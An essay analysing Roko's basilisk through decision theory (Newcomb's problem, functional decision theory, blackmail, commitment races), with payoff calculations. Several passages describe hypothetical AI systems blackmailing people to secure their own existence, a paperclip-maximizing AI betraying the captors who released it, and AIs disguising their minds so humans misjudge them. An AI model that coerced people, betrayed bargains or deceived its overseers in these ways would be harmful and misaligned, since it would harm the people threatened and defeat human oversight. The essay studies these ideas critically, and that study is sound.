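One of Bob's makers, Carol, could have designed him before Alice chose and given him the intention to punish a refusal. But then Carol, rather than Bob, adopted the plan. If she left him free to reconsider it, he has the same reason to drop it that MacIntosh found in everyone else whose threat has failed.

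Someone might still say that Bob should carry out the plan he *would* have adopted if he had existed early enough. Perhaps Alice can work out that plan, just as she could work out one he had actually made.

A plan that Bob would have made is a weak substitute for one he did make. A man whose house has burned down may be sure that he would have bought insurance if anyone had offered it, but he can't collect on a policy he never bought, and he owes no premiums on it. In Gauthier's argument, dropping a commitment is a problem because it conflicts with the agent's earlier act of sincerely committing himself. If Bob never committed himself, he can let Alice off without that conflict.

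It is also far from certain what Bob would have planned. If he had been around earlier, Alice might have adopted a policy of ignoring threats, and then he would not have benefited from making one. Even if the imaginary plan counted as real, it has failed, and on Gauthier's later view Bob should not carry out a single failed threat that leaves him with −1 instead of 0. Treating the plan as real would therefore help him only on the view that Gauthier gave up.

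A defender of the imaginary plan has one good reply, which is that Alice may have acted on what she thought Bob would have planned, whereas the insurance company never acted on what the man would have bought. If Bob is the kind of agent who honors such plans, and Alice can tell, she will comply, and he will get his 5 even though he did not yet exist to ask for it. Being that kind of agent would therefore have benefited him, but by the time he can decide anything, she has already refused. Defenders of logical decision theories, which also judge policies as wholes, answer that his decision and her earlier prediction of it are more closely linked than this suggests.

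## The link between a later choice and an earlier prediction of it

The standard example of a choice that someone has already predicted is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A man is offered two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor, who has been right about 99 percent of such choices, has already prepared the boxes and gone. She put the million in box B if she predicted he would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted he would take both.

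| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| He takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| He takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favored taking both boxes and 31 percent favored taking one. If it can be rational to give up $1,000 because of a prediction that somebody has already made, it might also be rational for Bob to give up 1 to punish Alice.

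### Three kinds of decision theory

Causal decision theorists take both boxes. They choose the act with the best effects, and nothing the man does now can affect what is in box B. If he thinks there is a probability *r* that box B holds the million, taking only box B is worth *r* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *r* is. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so people who reason this way usually find box B empty.

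Evidential decision theorists take only box B, because they choose the act that would be the best news. If the man learned that he had taken only box B, he could expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If he learned that he had taken both, he could expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

Logical decision theorists also take one box, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky proposed the first theory in this family, timeless decision theory, and the cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a third version, in which an agent asks which output of his decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate mental model of that procedure. If its output were different, both the man's choice and her prediction would change, so he compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box.

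Yudkowsky and Soares compare the link between a choice and a good prediction of it to the link between two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both work properly, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it would be odd to imagine one giving another answer while the other stayed the same. Both calculators may also happen to be pink, but if someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. For a logical decision theorist, a choice and a good prediction of it are related like the two answers, while a mere statistical correlation is like the matching colors.

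Another of their examples shows how this differs from choosing an act because it would be good news. A homeowner hears a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest, greedy and never wrong finds out whether the rumor is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000. In it, he explains that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, since paying would prove that she has no termites. Causal and logical decision theorists both refuse, because how she responds to such letters doesn't affect whether she has termites.

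Logical decision theories have a serious gap. To use one, an agent has to work out what else would be different if his decision procedure had an output that it does not in fact have, even though a fixed procedure cannot logically have a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of how to do this, and their formula assumes that the agent already knows what depends on what. This is easy to work out for two calculators, but it is much harder to say whether a living person's guess about an agent who doesn't exist yet depends on that agent's decision procedure. Much of the dispute about Roko's argument is about this question.

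### When a policy of punishing pays

In the running game, Alice is the predictor and Bob makes the later choice. Suppose she has his whole program before he exists, so that the program is a common cause of her prediction and his choice. If Bob is a logical decision theorist, he will see himself as deciding what the program does after a refusal, and Alice's prediction depends on that too.

His policy is worthwhile only if it changes what she does. Let *p*₁ be the chance that she complies if he would punish a refusal, and *p*₀ the chance that she complies if he would not. If he would punish, he can expect

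*b* × *p*₁ − *k* × (1 − *p*₁),

and if he would not, he can expect *b* × *p*₀. So the policy of punishing pays when

*b*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *k*(1 − *p*₁).

The left side is what he gains from the extra compliance, and the right side is what he expects to spend punishing refusals.

Suppose Alice predicts Bob correctly with probability *a*, whether or not he would punish, and complies exactly when she predicts punishment. Then *p*₁ is *a* and *p*₀ is 1 − *a*. With *b* = 5 and *k* = 1, the condition becomes 5(2*a* − 1) > 1 − *a*, so *a* must exceed 6/11, or about 55 percent. In general, *a* must exceed (*b* + *k*)/(2*b* + *k*). If *k* were 50 instead of 1, Alice would have to predict correctly about 92 percent of the time.

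| How Alice decides | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Bob's average if he would punish | Bob's average if he would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads his program perfectly | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| She predicts him correctly 90 percent of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| She predicts him correctly 6 times in 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| She tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| She is frightened and complies 9 times in 10, whatever he is like | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

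In the last two rows, Alice's guess does not depend on what Bob would really do, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀, the left side of the condition is zero, and punishing only leaves him worse off. Bob gains a lot from the frightened Alice, but she complies whether or not he would punish anyone, so her fear gives him no reason to be a punisher.

The calculation that Alice needs to do only a little better than a coin toss assumes that she acts on her prediction, and a weak prediction may not be worth acting on. Suppose she starts out thinking that only one in a hundred agents like Bob would punish. Her prediction would have to be more than 96 percent accurate to raise her estimate above her break-even figure of 0.2. If she starts out thinking that half of them would, a prediction that Bob will do nothing still leaves her estimate above 0.2 unless it is more than 80 percent accurate. At lower accuracy, she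 would comply whatever she predicted, and Bob would again have no use for a policy of punishing.

Bob's choice also depends on whether he can later find out how Alice made her decision. If he can see from her diary that she never had his program and was only guessing, he can adopt a policy of punishing only those refusers who could really predict him. This spares him the burden of punishing guessers, and he loses nothing, since a guesser couldn't have known which policy he had.

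### After Bob has seen the refusal

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the man doesn't know what is in box B when he chooses, but Bob knows that Alice refused. If Bob is a causal decision theorist, this makes no difference, because punishing her would get him −1 and letting her off would get him 0 whatever she had done. If he is an evidential decision theorist, it changes his answer. Before he heard what Alice did, he would have been glad to learn that he was a punisher, because that would have been evidence that she had complied. Once he knows that she refused, punishing her is no longer evidence about her choice, and it would still get him −1. So Bob lets her off under either theory.

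Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two problems with the same feature. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city for $1,000, which the hitchhiker can only pay once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both keep the money once in the city. They know this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. The other is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she predicts that the person choosing would leave the $1,000 in the other box behind on seeing both boxes full. Causal and evidential decision theorists would take both, so they nearly always find box B empty.

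A functional decision theorist takes only box B even when he can see the million in it. When he considers taking both boxes, he supposes that his procedure takes both whenever it sees them full, and that the predictor foresaw this and probably left box B empty, even though he now sees the million there. By this reasoning, taking both boxes gives him about $11,000 on average, while taking only box B gives him about $990,000.

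Bob can reason in the same way after a refusal. If Alice predicts him with 90 percent accuracy, a procedure that punishes refusals is worth 4.4 to him and one that doesn't is worth 0.5. He therefore punishes her, although he knows that doing so will now only lower his payoff by 1. He can reach this conclusion only by judging the policy as if he had not yet seen what she did. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. Their agent follows the best policy even when she knows that the predictor was wrong about her.

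Soares has defended paying the driver by dividing the problem into two cases. If the driver judged the hitchhiker wrongly, everybody agrees that keeping the money is better. If the driver judged correctly, a hitchhiker who would keep the money never reaches the city, so keeping it there is not a real possibility. This argument is awkward for Bob, because he punishes Alice only when she has predicted him wrongly. If she had predicted correctly that he would punish her for refusing, she would have complied. Everyone agrees that punishing her after a wrong prediction is a waste, so logical decision theorists have to defend it by what Bob would have gained from the same policy if she had been right.

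The hitchhiker has reached the city alive, and the man in front of the full boxes can leave with a million dollars, so each can regard the $1,000 as the price of something he has received. Bob has received nothing, and this difference led Gauthier to give up his defense of carrying out failed threats. Someone could therefore think the hitchhiker should pay but doubt that Bob should punish, although the two cases are alike if policies are judged only by their average value.

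### The causal theorist's reply

Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, argues that evidential reasoning about predictions confuses control over what one has reason to believe with control over the world. In his example, two boxes each contain $100 if someone predicted yesterday that you would take the left one, and $10 if she predicted that you would take the right one. Because the prediction is certain to be accurate, an evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 for the left box. Gallow asks how this would look to a friend who can see inside. If each box contains $100, you could have had the same amount for nothing by taking the right one, and if each contains $10, you are paying a great deal for something that makes no difference.

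A logical decision theorist would say that the friend is wrong to treat the contents as fixed, since they depend on a prediction of your choice. The example still suits the causal theorist's case against Bob, because Bob can see for himself, without a better-informed friend, that Alice has refused and that punishing her won't change that.

Causal theorists can admit that agents who punish do better against good predictors. They hold that the disposition to punish can be useful even though the punishment itself is irrational. Lewis said much the same about nuclear retaliation. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce and others defend taking both boxes in a similar way, by arguing that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrational people. A predictor might also give a million dollars to people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it a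 sensible way to choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the payoff in the alphabet case depends on how people decide, while in Newcomb's problem it depends only on which boxes the predictor expects them to take. A man who takes one box because he dislikes the color of the other gets the million too. They add that a causal decision theorist who heard about the problem early enough would choose to commit to taking one box, and they think that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is rational to act as if one had. The philosopher Simon Burgess agrees only that it is rational to commit. He thinks people should commit to taking one box before the predictor has all her information, but that anyone who hasn't done so by then should take both.

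If Burgess is right, Bob has missed his opportunity, since he does not exist during the first stage. He couldn't make up for this by rewriting his own program. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist who could modify himself would stop using causal decision theory for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. If Bob started out as a causal decision theorist, he might therefore make himself reliably punish people who have yet to predict him. He would have no reason to include Alice, who made her prediction before he could change anything. She would need evidence that his makers gave him a logical decision theory from the start, or that he would later adopt one and apply it to the past.

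### Yudkowsky's answer to Roko

When Roko published his argument in 2010, Yudkowsky replied angrily that people should not think about such agents in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. Many outsiders concluded that he and the site's other users believed the argument. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but had worried that some variant might be dangerous.

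In the same discussion he explained why he thought the threat doesn't work. He began with the objection most commenters had made, that a future agent would have no incentive to follow through. He added that causal decision theory makes this objection precise, because a later punishment can't improve the past.

Yudkowsky didn't want to rest his case on causal decision theory, which many people have challenged. Much of the criticism concerns the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On the orthodox view, two rational players who meet only once will both defect. Yudkowsky's theory was one of several attempts to show that they can cooperate if they know enough about each other. He conceded that most of these attempts also cast doubt on the objection that a future agent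 would have no incentive to carry out its threat, because they allow an agent to give weight to what others predicted about it.

He therefore relied on two further obstacles. One is the knowledge the target would need. On his theory, even two agents trying to cooperate need particular knowledge of each other. He thought that nobody alive, including himself, knew enough to make themselves a suitable victim of blackmail by a future AI system, even if they tried.

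The other problem is that the AI system would prefer to bluff. It does best if people comply because they believe in the punishment, and it then uses no resources on punishing anyone. Likewise, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best if the other player cooperates, expecting him to do the same, and he defects. To rule this out, the other player must know him extremely well. Yudkowsky thought two AI systems with deep knowledge of each other might manage this if both badly wanted to cooperate. He saw no reason for a human to go to so much trouble, even if it were possible, just to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out his threat.

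He said he was keeping other obstacles to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could exploit. As far as he knew, the threat did not work and had never caught anyone. The arguments he didn't publish can't persuade anyone else, but the two he did publish can be stated in terms of the running game. If Alice doesn't know Bob well, *p*₁ is close to *p*₀ because she can't tell a punisher from a harmless agent. If Bob can pass for a punisher without being one, *p*₀ rises toward *p*₁. In both cases, punishing gains Bob little or nothing.

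The argument from ignorance is less secure if Bob has a great deal at stake. For a causal decision theorist, his gain from compliance is irrelevant once Alice has refused, but in the condition for a policy it multiplies the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. Suppose her compliance is worth five million to him, punishing her still lowers his payoff by 1, and *p*₁ is one half. The policy is then worthwhile if being a punisher raises the probability that she complies by more than one ten-millionth. For the argument to hold, people's guesses about future agents must have practically no connection with what the agent would do, or a connection that works against Bob. It isn't enough that people know very little. The connection might well work against him, because people who thought that an agent would punish them might try to make sure that nobody ever built it, as Roko himself recommended. Then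 *p*₁ would be lower than *p*₀, and a policy of punishing would lose Bob some of the help he would have had without it.

### Whether the earlier guess was sensitive to the later choice

Soares has explained why a guess about what an agent will do may not depend on what the agent later does. He was discussing a promise, but the reasoning also applies to threats. Some people hope that an AI system with no concern for humanity might still leave people part of the universe, because agents who follow logical decision theories keep their side of a bargain. Soares thinks these people misunderstand such agents. The agents take one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on what they do, and they take both if someone fills the boxes without regard to what they will do.

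He imagines people holding captive an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. They would release it if they were sure it would give them half the universe. They study its code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50% chance that it would keep the bargain. On average, that would give them a quarter of the universe, which seems better than they can expect from the next system someone builds, so they release it. Much later, once it controls the universe, the system considers whether these people would have acted differently if it were going to betray them. It concludes that they would not, because they were guessing and many treacherous systems would have looked the same to them. Keeping the bargain would halve the number of paperclips it could make and could not have made its release more likely, so it keeps the whole universe.

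A later Bob can ask the same question about Alice. If she feared him because she had read a frightening essay, she would have read it and feared him even if he had been harmless. The people in Soares's story were at least looking at the actual system, while Alice may be thinking about an agent that nobody has begun to design.

Soares accepts that an agent who would keep a bargain has good reason to make its mind easy to read. But an agent who wouldn't keep it has even better reason to look easy to read. It could hide what matters in a part of its mind that people can't understand, while the rest looked trustworthy. Bob can't disguise himself before he exists, but his makers could disguise him. With a threat, the disguise would make an agent that wouldn't punish anyone look like one that would.

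### If Alice may be a simulation

Some versions of the argument don't need a link between Alice's prediction and Bob's choice. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post on LessWrong, supposes that a person's experiences could be part of a computer simulation. Alice might then be a simulation that Bob is running, in which case he already exists and can punish her as soon as she refuses.

The post also gives an argument that Alice is likely to be simulated. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever thinks about such threats, but almost everyone does if a future agent has filled the universe with simulated people who think about little else. Alice is thinking about them, which is 10,000 times as probable if such an agent has done this, so she should multiply the odds that she is simulated by 10,000.

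She can't learn the starting odds from the multiplication. If they were one in a billion, it raises them only to one in 100,000. The writer admits that the same reasoning would favor any theory on which most minds have thoughts just like one's own, and also doubts whether the step is valid, since on either hypothesis exactly one of these minds is the person asking the question. Commenters added that one can easily imagine simulators who would punish people for many other things, and that nobody can tell which of them to obey.

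Bob's motive is no clearer than before. A simulated Alice who complies can't help bring him into existence, and the original Alice made her choice long ago. The simulations could benefit him only if the original Alice complied because she feared being one of them, and only if that fear depended on whether he would really run them. Some people defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem by pointing out that the chooser may be a simulation whose choice the predictor is about to use. That defense works because the predictor runs the simulation before filling the boxes, whereas Bob would run his after Alice had chosen.

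### The argument that it may work on humans

In April 2026, another post on LessWrong argued that none of the usual objections is conclusive and that the threat may work on people. The post does not assume, as Roko did, that the agent is benevolent. Its agent only wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and it punishes people who thought about it and did not help.

The post's most important argument is a reply to Yudkowsky on knowledge. The post claims that most of a superintelligent mind has nothing to do with whether it punishes people, and that the decision depends on a short argument about whether punishing would have made people help. Humans can follow that argument as well as the agent can. Alice would not need to know Bob's whole program if they were both working through the same short argument.

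This is a fair criticism of the idea that a predictor must know everything about a mind. People often predict that a stranger will pick up a $100 bill rather than a $1 bill, knowing almost nothing else about the stranger. But the better bill is obvious, while the short argument about punishment has no obvious answer. If people would comply only with a real punisher, Bob has a reason to be one, and if they would do the same thing either way, he doesn't. The author acknowledges that either answer might confirm itself. To break the tie, the author cites the many people who still fear the idea despite the arguments against it. Their fear is evidence that *p*₀ is high, but not that *p*₁ is higher, since they are afraid without knowing what any future agent would do.

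The author also considers whether an agent might go through the argument in an isolated part of its mind and then ignore the result. The author answers that if the agent can rationally ignore the result, people who found the argument sound were mistaken. That is correct, but it doesn't help the frightened reader find out whether the agent can rationally ignore it.

The post suggests that the agent could lose less by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen share of the worlds where it exists. In the running example, punishing one refusal in 1,000 would reduce Bob's expected loss to 0.001. But Alice would then expect to lose only 0.01 by refusing, far less than the 2 she loses by complying. Bob would have to make the punishment more than 200 times as severe to make her comply again, and a more severe punishment may well increase his own loss.

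The post concludes that a rational person who has already thought about the threat in depth should give in to it, because a sufficiently terrible punishment outweighs everything else, even at a probability of 0.1 percent. A commenter objected that rational choice requires weighing how likely the suffering is as well as how bad it would be. The same commenter suggested that a better way to settle the matter would be to write out a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed and then check each step. Another LessWrong user, tailcalled, had argued that an agent has reason to modify itself to make such bargains only if they begin after the modification. Another user, Interstice, had pointed out that many different future agents might compete for influence over the same people, each with reason to punish anyone who obeyed a rival.

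The author replies to Interstice that agents able to compete in this way should also be able to coordinate. Perhaps they could, but they might just as well agree to leave humans alone, and Alice can't find out what they would agree on. In her calculation, a rival's punishment counts toward *q*, the probability that she suffers even if she complies. Even an enormous *h* gives her no reason to comply if she has no reason to think that *p* is larger than *q*.

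## What the target can do about the threat

Suppose Alice knows that Bob will carry out every threat he makes, because a machine, a vengeful temper or his decision theory makes him do so. She may still be able to influence whether he has any reason to threaten her.

Threatening Alice gets Bob 5 if she gives in and −1 if she refuses and he punishes her. Leaving her alone gets him 0, so he won't threaten her if he knows she will refuse. If he isn't sure, let *r* be the probability he assigns to her giving in. Threatening her then gets him 5*r* − (1 − *r*) on average, which is above zero only if *r* is more than 1/6. So he will leave her alone if he thinks the chance that she will refuse is more than 5/6, or about 83 percent. If he lost only 0.1 by punishing her, instead of 1, that threshold would rise to about 98 percent.

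The same holds if Bob comes later and considers a policy of punishing refusals. A target who always refuses will do so whether or not he has that policy, so punishing her can only make him worse off.

But once Bob has made the threat, Alice loses 10 by refusing and only 2 by complying. Her refusal now has the same problem as his punishment did, because she gains if he expects it but loses if she has to go through with it.

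### Blackmail by computer program

Yudkowsky and Soares examine this difficulty in a case they call *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program to publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, and the target can stop it only by paying $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects him to pay.

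When the letter arrives, causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they will pay and therefore sends them letters. Both would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A functional decision theorist compares two decision procedures. If his procedure pays, he receives the letter and loses $1,000. If it refuses, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly foresees this and never starts the program, so the theorist never receives the letter. He therefore refuses even when he imagines holding it.

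Now suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A refuser then gets a letter 9 times in 10,000 and loses $1,000,000 each time, or $900 on average. Someone who pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000. The functional decision theorist still refuses after getting a letter, even though he then knows that the blackmailer was wrong about him and that refusing will cost him $1,000,000. The two policies have the same average loss at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, but refusing would then lose only $110 on average, so the figure is probably a mistake.

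The mistakes cost the blackmailer money too. She gets $1,000 from each target who would pay and loses an average of $900 on each one who would refuse. If more than about 53 percent of her targets would refuse, she does better to give up blackmail, even though she is almost never wrong.

In the running game, let *t*₁ be the chance that Bob threatens someone who would comply, and *t*₀ the chance that he threatens someone who would refuse. A policy of refusing is better for Alice when

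*t*₀ × *h* < *t*₁ × *c*,

which with her numbers means that refusers must face the threat less than a fifth as often. Refusing gives her no protection from a Bob who threatens everyone alike. He would lose by it if most people refused, but that is little comfort to the people he punishes.

### Blackmail based on old evidence

An agent that expects blackmail might try to protect itself by changing its own program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who predicts such systems perfectly has made a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system $150 million each. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay.

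If the blackmailer has the system's current program, the case is much like mechanical blackmail. In *retro blackmail*, he has a copy of its original program instead. The system can rewrite itself after he gets the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes that possibility into account.

The system should rewrite itself so that it refuses to pay. If it follows causal decision theory, it won't do this. It reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, which nothing it does now can affect. If he concludes from the copy that the system will pay, he will release the virus even if the system has rewritten itself, and paying $100 million will then be better than losing $150 million. The system might even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher can work all this out from the copy, so he releases the virus.

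Judging whole policies solves the case in which the researcher has the current program, but it isn't enough here, because an agent could select the best policy and still think the copy decides independently. To refuse, the agent must also accept that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, as the logical decision theories hold.

Alice would have this problem if Carol, who is now building a punishing machine for Bob, used a diary Alice wrote ten years ago to decide whether to aim it at her. Alice's resolution today can't change the diary, so it can protect her only if the diary already shows the way of thinking that led to the resolution. Bob has less need of old evidence, because once he exists he can look up what Alice did.

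### Refusing once the threat has arrived

Many philosophers think that refusing at this point is a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody later. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

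He admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept. He also grants that people who refuse to pay may do better on average across a whole population, since blackmailers tend to avoid them. But among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better, and he sees no reason to prefer the comparison across the whole population.

One reader replied to Schwarz that a refuser could never receive a letter from a perfect predictor, so the case in which refusing ruins him is impossible. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is extremely reliable but not perfect. A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person reading the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case his refusal prevents the real letter. Schwarz said he was sure he was the real one. Soares and Fallenstein need only the weaker claim that a good agent acts *as if* it couldn't tell whether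 it was real or predicted. This fairly describes following a policy, but it won't persuade someone who can tell and wants to know why he should ignore what he knows.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which refusing to pay is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago, and who erred only once in a trillion trillion times, left a note saying she put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone else's opinion of you. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, because someone whose decision procedure picks the left box would almost certainly have found it empty and saved $100. MacAskill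 holds that, under any acceptable theory, people who know exactly what each option will bring them should take the better one.

Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft, replied that a decision problem has to include how people come to be in it. Before anyone makes a prediction, taking the left box is the better policy, since it saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether someone who can see the bomb should still take the left box.

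Like Lewis on nuclear retaliation, MacAskill thinks a disposition to refuse blackmail can be worth having even when refusing is irrational. Schwarz suggests that pride can give the same protection. Even under causal decision theory, someone can refuse if he would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. But the pride has to be strong. Alice's dislike of giving in would have to be greater than 8, the difference between her two losses, and in the $1 example the pride would have to outweigh ruin.

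MacAskill also points out that a predictor may know very little about the individual, perhaps only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If a blackmailer picks her targets from such statistics, one Scot's decision to refuse doesn't change the statistics about Scots, so on MacAskill's reading he should pay even under functional decision theory.

The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026) tries to make refusal easier to accept by treating it as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. This suits people who resolved long ago never to pay blackmail, but it is less clear what it offers someone who had never thought about blackmail before receiving a threat.

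Schwarz's objection is weaker in Alice's case than in the case of the man with the letter. She has received no letter, and no program is running. Bob doesn't exist and may never adopt a policy of punishing anyone, so she may still avoid being threatened. Unless someone like Carol has already set the punishment in motion, Alice can refuse without giving up a certain escape from a harm already on its way.

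### Threats and hard bargains

To refuse threats, Alice has to recognize them. One test is whether refusing would leave her worse off than if the other party had never existed. Bob's punishment would, but a man who won't sell his bicycle for less than $500 isn't threatening her, because she can walk away no worse off than if they had never met. This test works in simple cases, but people often disagree about what would have happened otherwise. An employer may see a strike as an attack on his business, while the union sees it as declining to work for the old wage. A future Bob might say that he brings everyone great benefits and only punishes those who didn't contribute their share.

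If Alice refuses every demand that seems unfair, she will lose many worthwhile deals. Yudkowsky has suggested a compromise for the ultimatum game. Suppose the players have $10 to divide and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she rejected everything below $5, she and a proposer who honestly thought $4.99 was fair would both get nothing. If she accepted everything, proposers would offer her almost nothing. So she should accept low offers some of the time, but just rarely enough that a proposer can expect less from making one than from offering $5.

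Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, gives a formula for this. She accepts an offer of *q* dollars below $5 with probability

(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01.

| Offer to the responder | Chance that she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

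Under the rule, the proposer always does slightly worse by offering less. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about the rule, explains that the loss is deliberately small because a low offer may be an honest mistake. The rule is informal, and nobody has derived it from a general theory.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to repeated games in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two players face four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If they disagree about what is fair, they can settle for something in between, provided that each gets less than he would have under the agreement the other considers fair. Then neither can gain by making up an idea of fairness that favors him.

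When Bob's demand is purely a threat, his fair share is nothing, so Alice should give in less than one time in six. If she gave in one time in seven, he would lose a seventh of a unit on average by threatening her. But she can calculate this limit only if she knows how much he gains when she gives in and how much he loses by punishing her. She knows neither about an agent that doesn't exist yet, so always refusing is safer than guessing the limit.

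### Who commits first

Alice can decide to refuse no matter what happens, and Bob can decide to punish every refusal. The table shows the results of combining these policies, with Alice's result first.

| | Alice does what is best at the time | Alice always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does what is best at the time | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bob punishes every refusal | −2, 5 | −10, −1 |

If Bob has bound himself and Alice hasn't, she complies. If she has bound herself and he finds out before binding himself, he has no reason to do so. If both have bound themselves, they get the worst result in the game. Each therefore wants to commit first, as in Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and one can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel.

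Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the incentive to commit first can push agents into binding themselves too early. The argument concerns agents who look only at the consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. They gain by committing before they learn what others have committed to, which also means before they have thought carefully.

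In one of his examples, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than your share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments to punish lock them into a war. The ultimatum rule would soften such a conflict, since each would only sometimes reject the other's terms.

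Kokotajlo says that who moves first in the race depends on when each agent learns about the other's commitments. If Alice imagines a future Bob who has already bound himself to punish her, and complies for that reason, she has in effect moved second, although she acted years before he did. If the order depended on the calendar instead, Alice would always win, because she could refuse before Bob existed, and once he could read about her refusal, he could see that punishing her would gain him nothing.

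Bob would then have to punish refusals without letting her actual refusal influence him. An agent might do this if it followed whatever policy looked best before it had seen any evidence. But this would be risky, because if most people turned out to refuse, the agent would have committed itself to punishing them all for nothing.

A driver in Chicken who sees the other's steering wheel lying on the road knows that the other driver can't swerve. Alice has no such evidence that Bob will punish her whatever she does. She can imagine a Bob who would, but she can just as easily imagine one who first checks whether people like her ever give in. If she treats the unyielding Bob's commitment as already made, she is responding to a commitment she made up. Only evidence about how somebody will build Bob could give her a reason to do that.

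One proposed way out of these races is to commit oneself before thinking about the other agent's reasoning. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about superintelligent AI systems, at first claimed that this made it easy to resist such influence. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small clash between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

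Alice could resolve to refuse before working out what Bob might do. She should be careful about binding herself irrevocably, though. Kokotajlo once resolved always to follow the policy that had looked best before he saw the evidence, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to this. Two agents who exist at the same time might agree that their commitments take effect only after a delay, so that they can withdraw any that clash, but Alice can't make this agreement with Bob because he doesn't exist yet.

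### Very large punishments

If the punishment is 10 million instead of 10, then by the rule that *p* × *h* must exceed *c*, Alice should comply whenever *p* is more than 2 in 10 million. It is hard to be that sure that Bob won't exist and punish her. Some people conclude that his credibility hardly matters, since he can always make up for low credibility with a larger punishment.

This argument still holds against a policy of refusing. With these numbers, refusing is better only if refusers face the threat less than one five-millionth as often as people who would comply, and Alice can hardly be confident that they do.

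A better reply appeals to rival threateners, like those that Interstice described. Diderot raised a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as Christians because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. He remarked that an imam could argue the same way. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5 in 10 million chance that one future agent will punish her for refusing to help create it, and a 4 in 10 million chance that another will punish her for helping. Helping would lower her chance of being punished by only 1 in 10 million, so she should refuse.

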